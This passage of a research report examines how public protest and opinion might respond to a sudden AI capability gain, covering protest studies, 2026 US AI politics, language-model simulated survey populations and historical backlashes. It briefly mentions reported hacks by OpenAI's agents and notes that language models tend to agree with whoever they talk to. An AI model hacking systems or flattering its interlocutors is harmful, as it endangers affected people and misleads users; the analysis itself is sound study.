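Comparing places with large and small protests cannot show whether protest changes votes, because the same political views may lead to both. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies across the United States for the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Rain kept some people at home. Among places with the same usual chance of rain in April, whether it rained that day was luck, so later political differences between the wet and dry places probably came from the rallies.

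Madestam and colleagues used rainfall on the day of the Tea Party rallies in April 2009 to estimate the effects of protest size. They estimate that where an extra 0.1% of the population protested, the Republican share of the vote was 1.9 percentage points higher in November 2010. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts. To check the results, they repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none of those dates produced as large a combined effect.

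The method assumes that rain affected politics only by reducing attendance. But rain could also have spoiled the speeches or the television pictures. If so, the study measures the effect of a successful rally more than the effect of each additional protester. Either way, the study is unusually good evidence that protest can cause political change.

Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there and went on to organise locally. If the rallies had worked by showing politicians what voters already thought, their effect should have faded as other information arrived, but it did not. A modeller could therefore have each march add new organisers, who keep recruiting after the news coverage has ended.

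The 1.9 points do not carry over directly to AI, because the Tea Party could support Republicans, whereas in July, people who wanted an AI pause had no party committed to one. Applied directly, the figure would imply a shift of almost a point from July's march in San Francisco, where the largest estimate of 400 people was about 0.05% of the city's population. The electoral effect also took almost 19 months to appear, so a model that includes an effect this large should also include the delay.

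### Does policy follow the average voter?

Even a large majority may not get the law it wants. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) checked whether the US government adopted each of 1,779 proposed policy changes within four years of a poll about it. After they accounted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the average citizen's views had almost no separate effect on whether a change was adopted.

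Bashir (2015) challenged the statistics behind this result. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, instead looked at how often each income group got the policy it wanted. They found that the rich and the middle class agreed on about 90% of policies, and that the rich won 53% of the disagreements and the middle class 47%. These figures are as reported by the Institute for Free Speech, an American group that opposes limits on political spending.

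Both findings can be true. Average voters may have little power of their own but often get what they want because richer people want the same thing. The dispute therefore matters most to a model of AI policy where the two groups disagree. If most affluent Americans also support safety standards, a modeller can expect more progress on standards than on a pause that wipes out the value of their shares. The industry's split makes prediction harder, because some of its money now supports regulation.

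The four-year window is a problem for both sides when they apply the data to a fast scenario. A proposal that became law after three and a half years would count as a success in the data, but it would come too late to affect a capability gain lasting three months.

### Laws that arrive before the event

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that President Trump has said he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this obstacle to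 favour light regulation.

Investigations are easier than legislation because a committee majority can start them. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. Within weeks of the invented disclosure, a committee could demand to know why the company stayed silent for three months, while a bill to protect office workers might take another year.

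California and Illinois show how slowly even willing states legislate. California's legislature passed a bill regulating the most advanced AI models in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a narrower one, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The law took effect in January 2026, nearly two years after the first bill appeared. Illinois's 2024 law against discrimination by AI in employment took effect on the same day.

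Both laws predate the incidents of 2026, so those incidents cannot have caused them. But an existing law can have an effect quickly in the next crisis. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, whereas the public took 97 days to learn of the Medicare intrusion. Public pressure from earlier years may therefore matter more during a sudden capability gain than anything the public does that month. Scenario designers should list the laws in force when the scenario begins.

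The federal government has tried to remove some of these state laws. Congress twice declined to override them in 2025, according to Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains that the order did not itself cancel any law, but it put California's at risk.

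The White House wanted to stop states from regulating how companies develop AI but was content to let them decide where data centres go, according to The National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026). This left local permits as one of the few ways an angry public could directly obstruct the industry.

### The pause in Texas

On 3 August 2026 Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to stop approving new data centres until they had audited the projects. According to WTOP News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026), more than 1,800 projects were waiting to connect to the state's main electricity grid. Their combined power requests were more than five times the grid's record peak demand.

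Abbott called this a pause on all new data centres, but the grid operator could stop only connections of at least 75 megawatts. Smaller sites and those with their own power plants could continue. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) estimated that about 300 large centres might face delays. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reported that Abbott extended the pause to environmental permits on 21 September and that the audit was due in December.

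Public pressure probably caused part of this decision. The year before, Abbott had wanted Texas to be the "epicenter of AI development", and he changed course as the backlash grew. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes the September order as one of several escalating steps before the election. But a governor might have audited a queue that enormous even if nobody had complained. The pressure better explains why he acted before the election and called a partial measure a pause on everything.

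He still lost to his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, who said the pause existed "in name only" and promised a moratorium. Nazzaro and Frazin also report that the state kept issuing some permits until it shut down an automatic system. A player in an exercise who announces a pause should therefore have to say which permits it covers and who will enforce it.

Pausing permits is a poor way to stop a sudden capability gain, even when the pause works. A large data centre usually takes a year or more to build, and the company in the invented disclosure already has the chips that run its system. A ban on new sites could limit how many customers the company can serve later, but it would not reduce what the system can already do. Developers could also build in another state.

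### From "a hoax" to an accord

The Trump administration refused to impose binding limits on AI companies in 2026, but its tone changed. On 29 September, the president and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord that recommends internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies rather than regulating them.

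Trump had dismissed doomsday fears as "a hoax" before he backed independent AI audits. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, links the change to the coming election and to public fear after a series of hacks by OpenAI's agents. That is plausible, but the hacks could have worried officials directly. Public pressure may explain why the president wanted an agreement that autumn. It explains less of what the agreement contained, because several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had already promised one of its main measures, the use of independent evaluators.

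The accord took 75 days from the first news of the Hugging Face attack, and putting it into practice took longer. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies did not agree until 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. Even if they meet these deadlines, the standards will be in place more than six months after the attack became public. In an exercise, companies should change their public statements as soon as an accord is signed and their practices some months later.

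### Customers, employees and frightened executives

A boycott can start within days because customers don't need anyone's permission. In a study of American companies, the sociologist Brayden King (2008) found that boycotts worked better when they attracted press attention and when the company's sales or reputation had already fallen. Boycotts therefore threaten companies through bad publicity as well as lost sales.

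The company in the invented disclosure would be hard to boycott. It has not started selling its system, and the likely buyers are employers who would save money by using it. A bookkeeper can cancel her own chatbot subscription but not her employer's contract. If consumers provide 30% of the company's revenue and one in ten of them leaves, the company loses about 3% of its revenue. Investors might accept that loss in exchange for a system that can do most office work.

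Employees can act just as quickly and are harder to replace. In 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after what NDTV Profit calls "massive pushback" from the company's staff over the Bores race. He had already given the same amount that year. The dissent fairly clearly stopped a political donation, but it did not change the company's research.

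The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" belongs to the same channel. A letter shows staff how many colleagues share their concern, much as a strike ballot does, but managers can ignore it unless they think the signatories might stop work. Laboratory staff may also be reacting to a system that the public has never heard of. Their letter is then news that could start public pressure, so a modeller should not treat every such letter as a result of public opinion.

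Fear of violence can reach an executive within hours. In the spring of 2026, Sam Altman's home was attacked, and somebody fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indiana councilman who had supported a data centre and left a sign reading "no data centers". A week after the attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, responded by asking people to tone down their warnings about AI and promising to explain its benefits better (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better'*). The response was fast, but it concerned how the industry talks about AI. Facilitators who expect frightened leaders to slow down should also consider that those leaders may hire guards and publish less about what they are building.

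### When the rival gets there first

If the company in the invented disclosure were Chinese, American anger might turn into support for the government, a shift that political scientists call a rally effect. President George W. Bush's approval rose from 51% to 86% within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. John Mueller, who described the effect in 1970, included dramatic technological developments, such as the Soviet launch of Sputnik, among the events that might produce it.

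A rival's success is less likely than an attack to unite people, because it can also look like the government's failure. President Eisenhower's approval did not jump after Sputnik. The political scientist Richard Brody argued that surges in a president's approval during a crisis depend on opposition politicians holding back criticism, because voters take this restraint as a sign that the president is doing well. With Democrats controlling Congress and already planning investigations, a president in 2027 could not count on their silence.

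In the 2026 CBS exit poll, most voters thought military action against Iran had been the wrong decision, which suggests that conflict abroad had not produced lasting support. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the slogan "beat China" did not resonate with voters where the party needed it to. But China had not suddenly overtaken the United States, and real evidence of a Chinese lead could have a much stronger effect than a slogan.

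Suspicion of China also led to criticism of the president. Reports in late October linked a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia to Chinese intelligence. Members of both parties then attacked the administration's handling of chip exports and pushed for stricter controls, according to Lau and colleagues. The Commerce Department issued a rule against one loophole on 16 November, less than three weeks after the first reports. Journalists and legislators drove this response, which did not depend on protests and came faster than any of the laws on AI safety.

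Leaders can use a rival's progress to justify what they already want, even if voters don't rally behind them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes how the administration defended its order against state AI laws as necessary to compete with China. A scenario about a Chinese breakthrough should therefore treat approval of the president, support for faster development, and support for negotiations separately. All three could rise together, and a president might still refuse to negotiate, as the president does in *AI 2027*.

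Pollsters could test the rally effect before a real breakthrough. They could describe the same system to everyone in a survey, tell a random half that an American company built it and the other half that a Chinese laboratory did, and ask whether the government should speed up, negotiate or require safety tests. The difference between the two groups' answers would give modellers a starting value for the size of the effect, although people may react less strongly to an imagined Chinese lead than to a real one.

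### Where people cannot protest freely

People in China cannot vote out their leaders, and openly opposing them is dangerous. A model of China therefore leaves out elections but still includes the leaders' fear of unrest. In November 2022, a fire in the city of Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese people blamed COVID-19 restrictions for trapping the victims. Protests spread to several cities within days, and the government dropped most of the restrictions on 7 December, 13 days after the fire.

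The protests may only have hastened that decision. The government had already begun to loosen the rules on 11 November, and the virus was spreading despite the restrictions. Still, a model in which an authoritarian government ignores the public would not have allowed for such a rapid reversal.

Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. Scenario writers can therefore include widespread online complaints about AI and job losses without assuming that people can organise a march. Polls are also less reliable where speech is censored, because people may hide their views from interviewers. The government then knows less about how close it is to a large protest, so a protest can surprise both the government and the protesters.

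More powerful AI could take away even this influence. Bullock, Hammond and Krier argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) that AGI could allow unprecedented surveillance and entrench authoritarian rule. In Granovetter's crowd of 100, everyone joins because one person is willing to start. If the police can identify and detain that person beforehand, nobody protests, even though the other 99 are as ready to join as before.

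## Simulating the public with language models

In Granovetter's and Epstein's simulations, the modeller has to decide beforehand how each headline changes a simulated person's threshold. Otherwise, someone with a threshold of 3 reacts the same way to a headline about three months of silence as to one about lost office jobs. A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce plausible text, can take the headline itself as input. In a language-model population, such a program generates the answers or actions of hundreds or thousands of simulated people.

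### How modellers build one

To estimate how Americans would react to the invented disclosure, a modeller first writes a profile for each simulated person. A short profile might describe a 46-year-old bookkeeper in Ohio who leans Republican. A richer one adds earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. Researchers usually copy the profiles from real respondents to keep the mix of people realistic. For *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), Das, Leduc and Guha drew 3,200 profiles from a survey of Canadian adults' skills. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a "digital twin" approach, in which every real member of a survey panel has one simulated counterpart.

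Software then puts each profile into a prompt with instructions for the language model to answer as that person. Each profile gets a separate prompt, so one answer cannot influence the next. The prompt in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) also lists claims and counterclaims on the subject and requires reasons with the answer.

The modeller then adds the event and a question about it to the prompt. For the bookkeeper, these would be a news report on the disclosure and the question of whether AI companies should pause. The modeller can also put the question to the same simulated bookkeeper without the news report, because nothing carries over from the first interview. A pollster can't do this with a real person, who would remember the first interview.

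Finally, the modeller weights the answers to match a census. If graduates make up half the simulated people but only 40% of adults, each graduate counts as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. If 60% of graduates and 40% of the others want a pause, support is 50% before weighting and 48% after. Weighting corrects the mix of people but not errors in their answers.

So far, the simulated people answer alone. To let opinions spread, the modeller specifies who follows whom. In each round, the software shows every agent (a simulated person who can act) some recent posts from the agents it follows. The language model then generates the agent's response, which may be a post, a reply, a share or nothing. The software stores what each agent has seen, and the modeller can poll everyone between rounds. Unlike in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, where the modeller sets each person's openness to influence,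 here that openness comes from the language model's training and its value is unknown.

*Generative Agents* (2023) tested whether news would spread among 25 agents in a small simulated town. One agent planned a Valentine's Day party, and 13 agents knew about it after two simulated days. The researchers also had 100 people compare how believable the agents' interview answers were. Believability was a sensible standard for characters in a game, but an answer can be believable even if hardly any real person would give it.

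### From silicon samples to 1,052 interviews

In 2023 the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced "silicon sampling". They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short self-descriptions based on participants in American election surveys, and compared its answers with those of real people from the same groups. The simulated votes matched the real ones closely, even for the 2020 election, which took place after the model's training text ended. However, the descriptions included the person's party, which is enough to predict most votes.

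Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used much richer profiles. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, twice, two weeks apart. They gave the same answer both times only 79.5% of the time, so no simulation could reasonably match them more often than that. The researchers therefore divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency. In the first version of the study, simulations built from the interviews scored 85% on this measure.

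A later revision of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. The last column of the table shows each accuracy figure divided by 79.5%.

| Basis for predicting a person's answers | Answers correct | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Earlier survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
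| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The first row makes 85% less impressive, since giving everyone the same answer already scores 75%. It also shows that a demographic profile adds almost no information about the individual, so a modeller who has only each person's age, sex, race and party is in effect simulating the majority answer for everyone.

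An ordinary statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, got 72.6% right. The language model does as well without seeing anyone's answers to those questions. This is its main attraction for modelling the disclosure, because nobody has answered questions about that yet, but it also means there are no real answers to check the simulation against.

### Tests against real surveys

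The largest recent test found large errors. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) compares three surveys from January to April 2026 with simulated versions of them. Each version used Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate between 3,398 and 6,700 of the people who had taken the real survey. Across nearly 300 questions, the simulated percentages were off by an average of 12 points, and on about 28% of the questions the average difference exceeded 15 points. Errors of that size would obscure even the 11-point rise in pessimism about AI that Quinnipiac found over a year.

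Simulated answers in Morris, Leff and Enns's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* came within 2.1 points of a real poll on President Trump's approval and within 1.8 on which party people would vote for in congressional elections. On newer or less prominent questions, the error was as large as 12.8 points. Using more recent models did not help. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, which used a sample of 2,000 adults in December 2025, found that simulated answers did not match real ones on either political or non-political questions. Verasight published both reports and sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results. But Pew's simulation missed Trump's approval by 12 points, so accuracy even on such a familiar polling question may depend on who builds the simulation.

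Simulations do better when they only have to rank questions by their average answer. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area, using each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 earlier questions. On 8 July 2026, before the next survey began, they registered predictions for 22 new questions. They then ranked the questions by average predicted answer and compared this order with the order from 1,161 real respondents. The rank correlation was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

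The simulation was even better at ranking the questions by how differently city and county residents would answer, with a correlation of 0.88, as high as that between two random halves of the real respondents. For differences between conservatives and liberals, the correlation was only 0.08. The two halves of the real sample reached just 0.35 there, because conservatives and liberals hardly differ on local businesses or opening windows. They differ much more on AI, so this failure may not carry over to AI questions, but the success with city and county residents may not either.

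A simulation can also rank results well and still make large errors on individual ones. The Baltimore simulation predicted that 64% of residents had opened their windows in the past day, when 37.5% had. For the invented disclosure, a modeller could reasonably use a simulated population to judge which of several headlines is likely to cause the most anger, but its estimate of the percentage of people who would be angry would be much less reliable.

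### Known failures

The errors Pew Research Center found are often very large. The table gives some of them, along with two from its *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026).

| Statement | Real adults | Simulated adults |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the United States from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| Canada's influence has been getting weaker | 23% | 77% |
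| Hispanic adults: at least somewhat likely to follow the World Cup | 43% | 97% |
| Republicans and those who lean Republican: favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |
| Correctly name a right that the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |

The first two rows show too little variation. Nearly half of Pew's questions had at least one answer that no simulated person chose. Richer profiles help somewhat. In the study by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was 70% as large as in the real answers with demographic profiles, and 87% with interviews and survey answers.

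A model of protest can fail completely if it relies on simulated people, because the unusual people whom a language model leaves out are often the ones who start a march. In Granovetter's model, a crowd with an average threshold of 25 goes from a tiny protest to an almost universal one when the standard deviation of the thresholds passes about 12.2. Suppose the real figure is 13.5, so nearly everyone would join. If simulated thresholds were compressed as much as the survey answers, their standard deviation would be about 9.5 with demographic profiles and 11.7 with richer profiles, and both simulations would predict a tiny protest.

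Simulated respondents also express too little uncertainty. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) reports that real respondents chose "not sure" on 16% of the opinion questions that offered it, while simulated ones did so on 4%, even though the prompt told the model that not knowing was realistic. A simulated poll on AI would therefore count many people with no real opinion as supporters or opponents.

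The World Cup and Israel rows show stereotyping, in which a common view within a group becomes nearly universal in the simulation. Pew found an average error of 15.1 points for black adults and 12.5 for white adults, although some of that gap could come from the smaller number of black respondents. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study in Singapore that also found uneven accuracy, with better results for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles. In Park and colleagues' data, the link between attitudes and ideology was more than twice as strong in simulations from demographic profiles as among the real participants. Simulations with this flaw could easily miss a movement like the one against data centres, which has brought Republicans and Democrats to the same meetings.

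The wording of the prompt matters too. James Bisbee and colleagues reported in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024) that minor changes in wording altered the simulated answers, and that the same prompt gave different results three months later. Real people are also sensitive to wording, as the polls on pausing AI show, so an accurate simulation would be too, but there is no reason to expect it to react to the same changes. Even with identical wording, Pew Research Center found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 produced a public with more extreme views than the real one, while Claude Opus 4.6 produced a more moderate one, so the choice of model could change how strongly the simulated public reacts to a scenario.

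A simulation can also look accurate because of leakage, meaning that the language model has already seen the results it is supposed to predict. A model trained on articles about a poll may repeat the published percentages. *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* (2023) warns that agents in a simulated crisis might likewise replay real events. If someone used a model trained in 2027 to simulate the public's reaction to the Hugging Face attack, the agents might stay calm because the training text included news reports that the polls had barely moved.

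### Simulated societies

OASIS, an open-source simulator from 2024, can run up to a million agents on imitations of X and Reddit. It roughly reproduced how widely real posts spread, though its chains of sharing were shorter than the real ones. Groups of agents adopted more extreme opinions as they talked. Agents also followed the crowd more readily than people do. When a comment started with a dislike, they tended to dislike it too, whereas real users often defended it. In a protest model, agents like these would join after fewer others had joined than real people would need.

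AgentSociety, which researchers at Tsinghua University published in 2025, gives more than 10,000 agents homes, jobs, daily routines and social contacts. Its experiments covered political polarisation, inflammatory messages, a universal basic income and a hurricane. Agents who discussed gun control only with people on their own side often became more extreme, while those who heard the other side mostly became more moderate. In the hurricane experiment, agents travelled less when the storm struck, as real residents had done.

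These results are encouraging but weaker than they look, because language models are trained on the research on echo chambers and on many reports of people staying at home in storms. An agent can therefore match a textbook's predictions without behaving as people do. A stricter test would compare the simulation's output with figures that were unpublished when the model's training ended, such as how many people shared a particular post in each of six consecutive hours.

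The agents in other simulations drift towards agreement. Das and colleagues cite research in which language models tended to agree with whoever they were talking to and to converge on a consensus, and *Simulating Public Administration Crisis* warns that long runs may make agents' behaviour uniform. If a simulated public calms down two months after the disclosure, the modeller can't tell whether the argument has faded or the calm comes from the models' tendency to agree. Running the same network with no event would help, since the disclosure can't have caused any agreement that develops in that run.

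Simulating more people will not solve these problems. *S²-MAS* (2026) presents 500 million simulated people, calibrated with real survey data. A population that large removes almost all chance variation between samples. However, if the same language model generates every answer, a sample of 500 million will have the same systematic errors as a sample of 1,000.

### An event without precedent

Public reaction to a sudden capability gain is particularly hard to simulate because no training text describes how people reacted to one. Pew's simulations had trouble even with ordinary political news. Trump's real approval fell from 37% in January 2026 to 34% in April, but the simulated figure was 46% both times, according to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026). Pew had last measured approval that high in February 2025. The simulation mainly missed the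 decline among Republicans.

A modeller can put the latest news into the prompt, but the language model still has to infer how people would react from older material. For the invented disclosure, that material would include the release of ChatGPT, factory closures and many stories about rogue computers. An agent that draws on the stories may behave like a film character, who would rarely carry on with daily life after reading about a dangerous machine.

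Simulations also tend to exaggerate how much people react. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments on both the participants and their simulated counterparts. Simulations based on demographic profiles typically produced effects 8.2 times as large as the real ones, and those based on interviews and survey answers still produced effects 4.9 times as large. Effect sizes are measured relative to how much people vary, so part of this exaggeration comes from simulated people being too alike. The simulations largely put the five effects in the right order, with a correlation of 0.92, but five experiments are very few. If percentages were also inflated about fivefold, a real shift of two points after the disclosure could appear as a shift of about ten.

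One remedy is to start from a conventional estimate and use the language model only to adjust it. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) simulated how passengers would respond to the closure of a metro line. Without a starting estimate, 45% of the affected riders changed their behaviour, and the length of the delay made little difference. With a standard estimate of how travellers respond to delays, the share was 11.8%. Neither figure has been confirmed, because the closure has not happened yet, and Imam sells the software. For AI scenarios, a modeller could start from the shift after the Hugging Face attack, which was a few points at most, and ask which groups would move more than others.

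Language models may be even less suited to predicting protest than opinion. In economic games run by Park and colleagues, simulated people's choices were closer to the ones that earn the most money than the real participants' choices were. Basing the simulated people on interviews with the participants did not fix this. Protest resembles one of these games, in which everyone gains if enough people contribute but each person does best by leaving it to others. Agents that chose this way would stay at home. Additional training on the participants' answers produced the opposite error, making the simulated players too generous. A simulation could therefore have too few protesters or too many, depending on how the developer trained the model.

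### Asking an AI what people think of AI

In this field, a language model also simulates opinions about systems like itself, and its developer may be the company people are angry with. Developers train their models to be helpful and agreeable assistants, which could make simulated people too favourable towards AI. The opposite bias is equally plausible, since the training data includes decades of warnings about AI and the models may have learned to bring up its risks too often.

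Das and colleagues asked 3,200 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to rate 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy. Of the ratings for support, 99.5% were in the upper half of the scale. This may not show enthusiasm for AI, since the strategy includes free training for everyone, which real people might also like. The researchers did not treat the ratings as estimates of Canadian opinion. The agents did not simply praise everything, because they were less positive about whether they would benefit. Among agents who had never used a digital device, only 12.3% of the benefit ratings were in the upper half.

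Researchers could easily test for such a bias directly. They could simulate a real survey with 20 questions on AI and 20 on other technologies, and check whether the simulated answers about AI are wrong in a consistent direction. They could also simulate the same population once with an Anthropic model and once with an OpenAI model, and ask each version about both companies. If each version trusted its model's developer more than the other company, researchers should not use it to predict how the public would judge that developer's three months of silence.

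*Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that base models, which developers have not yet turned into assistants, are better suited to simulating what people would write. Their output might also reflect less of an assistant's view of AI. But base models are trained on the same film plots and warnings about AI as assistants are, so using them would remove only one possible source of bias.

### Language models at the gaming table

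A language model can also run an exercise or play a character in one. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 works from 2020 to 2025 on AI in wargames. They classified games by whether the players can propose any move and whether the adjudicator can invent what happens next. Exercises about a sudden capability gain usually allow both. Few researchers had tried to automate such games before language models became capable enough. In early experiments with a more scripted wargame, language models reasoned poorly, made up facts and broke the rules.

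In the small game by Contrary Research, each of the five teams secretly submits up to three actions in ordinary language. A language model acting as game master processes all the actions together and narrates the next six months. The game has no dice, so if a team leaks a safety concern to a newspaper, the model alone determines whether the country is outraged. It may exaggerate this reaction, as it does the results of experiments.

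Still, an automated facilitator has the advantage that the organisers can submit the same moves 100 times and count how often a mass protest follows. A human facilitator would tire and start repeating the same answer. The count would describe the language model rather than the public, but it would show whether the protest in the actual game was typical of the model or a fluke. Repeating the runs with another company's model would show how much the result depends on which company's model is used.

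The AI Futures Project's exercise with human players has a single role for the public and the press, and the project plans an online version. Language models could avoid two weaknesses of that role. The software can show simulated citizens only what the press player has published, and it can divide the role among 500 agents, who might disagree about a question or ignore it. The split in their responses would be no more accurate than the simulated polls, so the facilitator should treat it as a suggestion.

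### A check before using the results

A modeller can test a simulated population by having it predict the results of a poll taken after the language model's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. That survey is a good target for any model with an earlier cutoff and no web access. A poll that has not started is safer, because developers may add newer text after the stated cutoff. The modeller should fix the language model, prompts and predictions before the first real interview, as Bafna and colleagues did, and save a dated copy where others can see it.

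One simple score is the share of predicted answers that would have to move to another option to match the poll. In 2026, 52% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited, and 39% gave neither answer. Suppose a simulation had predicted 60%, 5% and 35%. The differences are 8, 4 and 4 points, which add up to 16. This total counts each misplaced answer twice, once in the option it should leave and once in the option it should join, so 8% of the answers would have to move.

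That score means little without a simple baseline for comparison. The easiest baseline is to assume that nothing has changed since the last poll. In 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited, so this assumption would have missed the 2026 figure by only two points, compared with eight for the simulation. Imam similarly found that his system had a larger error than the assumption that each group still differed from the national average as it had before. He tested both on surveys from after the release of the model underlying his system. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 did slightly better than that assumption, though their training text may have included some of the surveys.

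In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting more harm than good from AI stayed near 55% from March to September 2026. A modeller could test a simulated population on this period by using a language model with a cutoff before April, giving the population the March result and the main AI news of the following six months, and asking it the same question. If it predicts a jump to 70%, the modeller has no reason to believe the jump it predicts after the invented disclosure. A correct answer would be only modest evidence, because a population that correctly predicts an almost unchanged figure may still be wrong about the effect of mass layoffs. For a scenario about sudden change, the modeller should therefore also try to predict a shift in opinion.

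## Which historical backlashes serve as reference cases

Polls about AI cover only a few years, and none captures a reaction to mass layoffs or a disaster. To estimate how strong such a reaction might be and how long it might last, modellers use reference cases, which are historical episodes involving earlier technologies. Three recur in writing on AI: machine-breaking in England in the early nineteenth century, nuclear power, and genetically modified (GM) food.

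### Who cites which episode

Nuclear technology is probably the most popular comparison, but writers draw very different conclusions from it. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) argues that failures of either technology could be catastrophic and irreversible, but that fission needs rare materials and complex plants, whereas a released AI model is easy to copy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the scholarship, deals mostly with treaties and institutions. For example, it treats the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a warning against proposals that lock in one side's lead. Such comparisons may help diplomats, but they give modellers no estimate of how voters would react.

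In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, the research group AI Impacts argues that regulation could plausibly stop progress in AI for about 50 years while the rest of society carried on much as before. Its main evidence is that something similar happened to nuclear power in the United States.

Campaigners use nuclear history as encouragement. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, argues that the world dealt with nuclear risks because the public was worried about them. The sceptics he talks to also draw on history, telling him that people always expect new technology to cause a catastrophe and it never does.

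GM food is a reference case for people who want to know whether protest works. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI* asks whether protesters could bring about a pause in US AI development. Its author, who had taken part in AI protests, spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of GM crops and surveyed six historians. GM food seemed a good match because European protesters beat a rich industry without a disaster to point to. *Efficacy of AI Activism* compares six protest cases. A reader objected that none of the industries in those cases could have spent tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that AI is more like the railways, which governments considered vital to national competitiveness.

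Machine-breaking comes up less often than its fame suggests. In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute gave 12 people, including two former members of Congress, hopeful stories about life with AI in 2045 and asked how the world could have got there. Over lunch the organisers presented three historical cases, and the participants then tried again. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) reports that the afternoon's discussion was broader. Nobody formally measured the effect of the cases, though, and the discussion might have broadened anyway because the participants had already spent a morning on the stories. The case about labour concentrated on wages, such as those of handloom weavers, which more than halved in real terms between 1806 and 1820. The political response it described was the slow growth of unions and socialist parties, and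 the Luddites were mentioned only once, in a different case.

Discussing history did not settle arguments in that workshop. Some participants thought regulation had killed innovation in the railways, while others blamed the unions. Lempert and colleagues suggest giving the historical cases to only some groups, which would at least show whether the cases change what people expect.

### Luddites and Captain Swing

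The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the attacks started in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread mainly to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812. Luddites also wrote petitions, held public protests and sent letters to officials and industrialists.

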